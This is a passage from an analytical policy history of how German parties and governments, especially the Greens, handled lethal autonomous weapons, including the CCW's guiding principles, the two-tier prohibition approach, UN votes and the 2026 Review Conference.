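Altmann and Sauer had explained the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). If two navies face each other in a crisis with swarms of armed drones close together, an attack would take seconds, and a side that waits for a human decision may lose its drones before it can use them. Both sides therefore have a reason to let their software return fire automatically. Neither can test its program against the other's, which is secret. One program might mistake a glint of sunlight for a missile launch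 and fire, the other would respond, and the two sides could be at war before any commander understood what had happened.

The drones in the example attack other drones and ships, so a ban limited to strikes against people, like the rule the EU later adopted for its defence fund, would leave much of the danger in place. The argument also counts against relying on national restraint alone, because a navy that keeps humans in control may be at a disadvantage in this situation if its opponent does not. It therefore needs some assurance that the other side is following the same rule.

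Altmann favoured an international prohibition and had worked on how to verify it. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), he and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed that armed forces record the human decision behind each attack. The forces would keep the recordings secret but deposit a short cryptographic code computed from each one. If another state questioned an attack, inspectors could check the recording against its code to see whether it had been altered since. The method would not reveal a weapon's hidden ability to operate without humans, and it depends on states handing over records after an incident. It still addresses verification more concretely than anything in the Green motion.

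### The eleven guiding principles

The CCW's parties met a week after the expert session and adopted eleven guiding principles on 15 November 2019. The Group of Governmental Experts had agreed on ten of them in August 2018 and added the third in the list below at the session Keul attended. In shortened form, they are:

- International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including possible LAWS.
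- Humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- The interaction between humans and machines should ensure that weapons are used lawfully, and its extent depends on the weapon and the situation.
- States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
- States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it.
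- They should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the risks of proliferation and terrorist acquisition.
- Risk assessment and mitigation should accompany design, development, testing and deployment.
- States should consider how the new technologies could help them comply with international law.
- Policy measures should not treat the technologies as if they were human.
- Measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
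- The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue and seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

None of the principles prohibits a weapon, and none is legally binding in itself. Several repeat existing obligations, such as the duty to review new weapons, which is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The principles also do not state that a human must control the selection and attack of targets. The third refers to "human-machine interaction", a looser term that states with very different views could accept.

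The parties met almost none of the motion's demands. They opened no treaty negotiations and declared no moratorium. They extended the expert group's work through 2021 and asked it for recommendations on a "normative and operational framework", which could lead to a treaty or to further voluntary guidance. They came closest to the motion by agreeing that humans remain responsible. That does not guarantee human control, which has to exist before an attack, because a commander can be held responsible afterwards for an attack they had no chance to stop.

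The principles were a partial success for the government. Maas had promoted them in September through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a Franco-German diplomatic initiative. Russia, the United States and China accepted them, which supports the view that states will agree to sufficiently modest wording. But the principles fell short of the declaration Germany had proposed because they did not affirm human control.

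### A technology assessment and a last motion

In October 2020, the Bundestag's education and research committee submitted a long technology assessment, *Autonome Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020), published as Drucksache 19/23672. Such reports inform members but do not bind the government. The assessment starts with how to define autonomous weapons, which had been a problem throughout the dispute. It compares definitions and distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous systems.

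In the last weeks of the term, Die Linke called on the government to abandon the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a project by Germany, France and Spain to build a fighter aircraft accompanied by drones. In its motion of 22 June 2021 (Drucksache 19/30935; Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), the party considered the project's costs incalculable and the project itself a long-term danger to peace. It wanted Germany instead to declare a unilateral moratorium on developing and buying autonomous weapons until UN negotiations on a ban had succeeded.

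The Greens' 2019 moratorium covered the same two activities but would have ended once an instrument of international law existed. A treaty that only regulated autonomous weapons could have met that condition, whereas Die Linke's moratorium would have continued until there was a ban.

The larger difference was that Die Linke's motion called for an end to FCAS by name. The government defined autonomy so narrowly that it could have declared the Greens' moratorium without cancelling any project, but it could not have used that definition to avoid Die Linke's demand. The Bundestag's budget committee released the money for the next phase of FCAS on 23 June, the day after the date of Die Linke's motion.

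## The Greens in government and back in opposition, 2021 to 2026

In December 2021 the Greens formed a government with the SPD and the liberal FDP, and the Green politician Annalena Baerbock became foreign minister. Katja Keul and Tobias Lindner, two of the three members who had led the written questions of 2018, joined the Foreign Office as ministers of state and so shared responsibility for the diplomacy they had criticised.

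### Two added words

In their 2021 coalition agreement, *Mehr Fortschritt wagen*, the SPD, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen and the FDP rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are "vollständig der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen" (completely removed from human control). They promised to actively advance the international Ächtung (proscription) of such weapons. The pledge does not mention a treaty or a moratorium.

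In August 2022, Die Linke submitted a list of questions titled *Internationale Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme*, in which Al-Dailami, Hunko and Nastić pointed out that the coalition had adopted the 2018 wording but added "lethal" and "completely". They asked why, and argued that "completely" left a lot of room for interpretation because nobody had settled when a weapon counts as completely autonomous. The promise had thus narrowed with each version since 2013, when CDU, CSU and SPD had wanted to outlaw even "fully automated" weapons under international law.

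The Greens had used similar wording in their own motions, but their 2019 motion went further than the coalition agreement by including weapons without genuine human control.

The Greens conceded more openly on armed drones. They had opposed them in 2013 and again in 2018, but the new coalition agreement allowed the Bundeswehr to arm its drones.

### Geneva after the invasion of Ukraine

The new government had been in office for less than a week when the CCW's parties met for their Sixth Review Conference. They did not agree to negotiate a ban. Al-Dailami and colleagues blame vetoes by the United States, Russia, Britain and other states. Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and in March 2022 it boycotted a session of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In *Das Scheitern der VN-Expertengespräche zu autonomen Waffensystemen*, a paper for the Berlin institute SWP, Hoffberger-Pippan,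 Vohs and Köhler (2022) reported that some states were already privately calling the Geneva talks a failure. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues thought the coalition's promise was becoming a mammoth task.

During the same session, 23 states signed a text that called on the group to work towards prohibiting autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements. Germany did not sign. The text covered more weapons than the coalition's position did, since a weapon can be too unpredictable to use lawfully without being completely outside human control. Germany could have signed without Russian consent, so Russia's boycott does not explain the decision. In June 2022 the government told the Bundestag that it would continue to work actively for an Ächtung, but again only of weapons completely removed from human control.

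### The two-tier approach

Germany instead supported a proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) set it out in a working paper for the GGE that August. They started from the principle that weapons which cannot comply with international humanitarian law are already prohibited in effect. States would then make two commitments:

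- They would not develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command".
- They would develop and use other lethal weapons with autonomous functions only under certain conditions, including a legal review, appropriate human control, human responsibility and measures to reduce risk.

The seven states said that, to maintain human control, commanders and operators should understand a weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. They should limit the type of target and the area and duration of the mission, and take the critical decisions on the use of force. A human should approve any substantial change to the mission. Operators should be able to switch the weapon off when necessary, "unless technically not feasible".

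Germany had already taken this approach before the Greens took over the Foreign Office. SWP notes that France and Germany distinguished between fully and partially autonomous systems at the Geneva talks in 2021. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, found in its *CCW Report* in 2022 that the vast majority of participating states supported some version of two tiers.

Germany had nevertheless moved closer to the 2019 motion. The 2017 plan for a declaration contained no prohibition, but the first tier prohibits development and purchase, which the Greens had wanted to suspend, as well as production and use. The second tier also sets out what human control involves, which the motion had not defined when it demanded such control.

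The two texts differ more in which weapons they would prohibit. An army has little reason to buy a weapon that operates outside any chain of command, so the first tier may cover almost nothing that anyone plans to build. Reaching Critical Will reported that Ireland told the GGE that saying "weapons that are illegal are illegal" did not fulfil the group's mandate. The campaign Stop Killer Robots also thought it was not enough to prohibit what was already unlawful.

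The radar-hunting drone described earlier shows the gap between the 2019 motion and the paper of the seven states. The motion would ban the drone if its crew has no contact with it after launch. The paper would probably put it in the second tier, where a state could buy it after a legal review, because the crew has already chosen the area, the time and the type of target, and the exception for technical feasibility could cover the missing off switch.

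SWP also criticised the restriction to lethal weapons, because other weapons can cause great suffering too and it is hard to draw a line between the two kinds. This objection applies equally to the Greens' motions.

The working paper leaves open whether the result should be a treaty. It refers to a "normative and operational framework" and to commitments, which states could put into a protocol or a declaration. A two-tier approach can also take the form of a treaty. In 2023, António Guterres, then UN secretary-general, recommended that states adopt a legally binding instrument by 2026 to prohibit weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons.

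### Votes in New York

On 22 December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Germany voted in favour, according to *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*, a policy paper by two German peace organisations (Çetin and Menninger, 2024). The resolution asked Guterres to collect states' views and report on them. In 2024, 161 states supported a second resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots. In a working paper that November, Germany congratulated Austria and the other sponsors on the resolution's broad support and thanked them for underlining the GGE's central role (Germany, 2024).

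The Greens had left office by the time of the third resolution, in 2025. That resolution received 156 votes in favour and urged the CCW's parties to complete their work on an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). None of the three resolutions opened treaty negotiations, so a vote in favour committed a state to very little.

Because the Assembly decides by majority, Çetin and Menninger point out, it could start treaty negotiations without Russian or American consent, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Germany did not want to negotiate a treaty there. In its 2024 paper it promised to keep seeking an "effective prohibition" of fully autonomous weapons within the CCW, which it called uniquely suited to the task.

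### Did the Greens give up their demand?

Whether Germany called for a binding treaty in these years depends on how explicit a call has to be. Çetin and Menninger, who are critical of the government, write that it had publicly supported a legally binding rule, and they list Germany as a supporter of a binding instrument and France as undecided. That would be a change from 2018, when the government avoided the question of a treaty mandate. But in its paper of November 2024, Germany referred to prohibitions and regulations without saying they should take the form of a treaty.

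The moratorium provides the strongest case that the party abandoned its demand, because it was the one measure Germany could have adopted alone, and Germany did not adopt it. Çetin and Menninger found no national law or other concrete measure that would effectively regulate the development and use of autonomous weapons. The need for consensus in Geneva cannot explain this lack of national action. The SPD is also hard to blame, since its parliamentary group had rejected such weapons in the previous term.

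Çetin and Menninger also describe German diplomacy as cautious. Germany attended a large conference in Vienna in April 2024 but had not endorsed its final text by that autumn. It praised regional meetings in the Philippines, Trinidad and Tobago and Sierra Leone, but the Foreign Office did not officially take part. Germany and Namibia jointly led the negotiations on the UN's Pact for the Future, whose first draft urged states to create a binding instrument. In the version adopted in September 2024, states agreed only to keep discussing an instrument, without prejudging its nature. Çetin and Menninger see Germany as a donor and bridge-builder that does not put enough pressure on other states.

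A defender of the Greens could answer that the motion had asked the government to work within the CCW, so the party did not break its word by staying there. A country that mediates between others also has to keep the text acceptable to them. Between 2017 and 2024 Germany went from proposing a declaration without any prohibition to seeking an "effective prohibition". It kept France as a partner for the 2022 working paper, which four other EU states also supported, although this was far from the common EU position that the Greens had demanded. On this reading, the party accepted a narrower ban because such a ban had a chance of adoption.

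Both accounts fit parts of the record. The argument for achievable steps is convincing for the two-tier paper, which many states supported, but it does not explain the position on the moratorium or the refusal to join the 23 states in March 2022. It also depends on those steps leading to an agreement, which the consensus rule made doubtful from the start.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made a German moratorium on autonomous weapons harder to defend. In 2019 the Greens had argued that such weapons would start an arms race and make war more likely. After the invasion they supported arms deliveries to Ukraine, which relied heavily on drones. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that finds its target alone can still strike. Çetin and Menninger cite the Ukrainian Saker Scout, which can identify and attack targets where communications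 are blocked. A moratorium until a treaty existed would have kept Germany from developing or buying such weapons for itself, while Russia, which was resisting the treaty, remained free to build them.

The government also planned to supply Ukraine with AI-guided drones that the German company Helsing had developed with a Ukrainian partner, according to the AfD questions printed in the Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025). The drones would not depend on radio or GPS for guidance, but that does not establish whether a human selects the target, which determines whether the 2019 motion would have covered them. The Greens' moratorium would not have stopped exports in any case.

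### The new government and its loitering munitions

The CDU, CSU and SPD again formed a coalition government in May 2025, and the Greens went back into opposition. The new government's position on autonomous weapons closely resembled the one the Greens had represented in office. The government set it out in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), its reply of 1 April 2026 to the AfD, which had asked how Germany could argue for prohibitions in Geneva while helping NATO develop technical standards for the same weapons.

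In its reply the government distinguished three groups: weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejected fully autonomous weapons and said it was working internationally for a prohibition ("Verbot"). It wanted international rules for weapons with autonomous functions under human control.

"Verbot" (ban) is a clearer word than "Ächtung" (proscription), and the Greens had found that clarity lacking in 2019. But the government applies it only to weapons completely beyond human control. It has also added a middle category that it did not use in 2018, when it described all of the Bundeswehr's systems as either remote-controlled or automated. Germany can therefore now acknowledge autonomy in its own weapons and still support a ban.

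This matters for the loitering munitions that the Bundeswehr is acquiring. The AfD called a recently announced purchase remarkable after almost two decades of German hesitation over armed drones. The government said that credible NATO deterrence, including with AI-supported loitering munitions, was essential to German security, and that the armed forces needed to introduce AI-supported weapons.

The government's answers on human control were general. It said that the Bundeswehr always follows the law and its rules of engagement when using AI, and that contracts with manufacturers let it influence how they train their software. The defence ministry has a 46-page concept for AI, and its risk management also considers the risks of not using the technology. But the reply contains no minimum time for an operator to intervene and no requirement that a human confirm each strike. When the AfD asked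 who is responsible under international law if a software error leads to an attack on civilians, the government answered that this could only be assessed case by case.

This continuity is awkward for the Greens. If they again introduced a motion for a treaty and a moratorium, the governing parties could reply that a Green-led Foreign Office had secured neither. A more specific demand, such as a fixed standard of human control for the new munitions, would be harder to dismiss this way.

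### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had until 2026 to produce a "set of elements of an instrument", and its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wanted to send a finished text to the Seventh Review Conference that November. According to Reaching Critical Will, some participants complained early in the year that his draft lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript, and left open whether the instrument would be binding.

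That consensus required major concessions. *Maschine am Abzug* (Rohrbach 2026) describes how American and Russian delegates attacked even wording that had seemed settled for years. The group removed the references to ethical standards and human rights, along with the requirement that a human check targets generated by AI. It also weakened or removed passages on applying existing law, for example on when a state must review a weapon again after a software update. The requirement to check targets would have been particularly relevant to AI-supported munitions, because it concerns what an operator has to do before a strike.

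By then more than 70 of the CCW's 128 parties supported binding regulation, and Peru, which chaired the responsible committee, proposed drafting a new protocol by 2028. This was close to what the Greens had asked Germany to demand in 2019. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

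The proposal shrank over the following days. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main parts in brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

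Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the parties will now continue their talks until 2028, and taz's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026) called the result a minimal consensus. The decision does not rule out a protocol, but adopting one would again require every party to agree. Russia refused wording that described the two tiers Germany had promoted since 2022, so even the approach meant to attract consensus was left out of the mandate. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, a step that neither the Greens' motion nor their Foreign Office had proposed.
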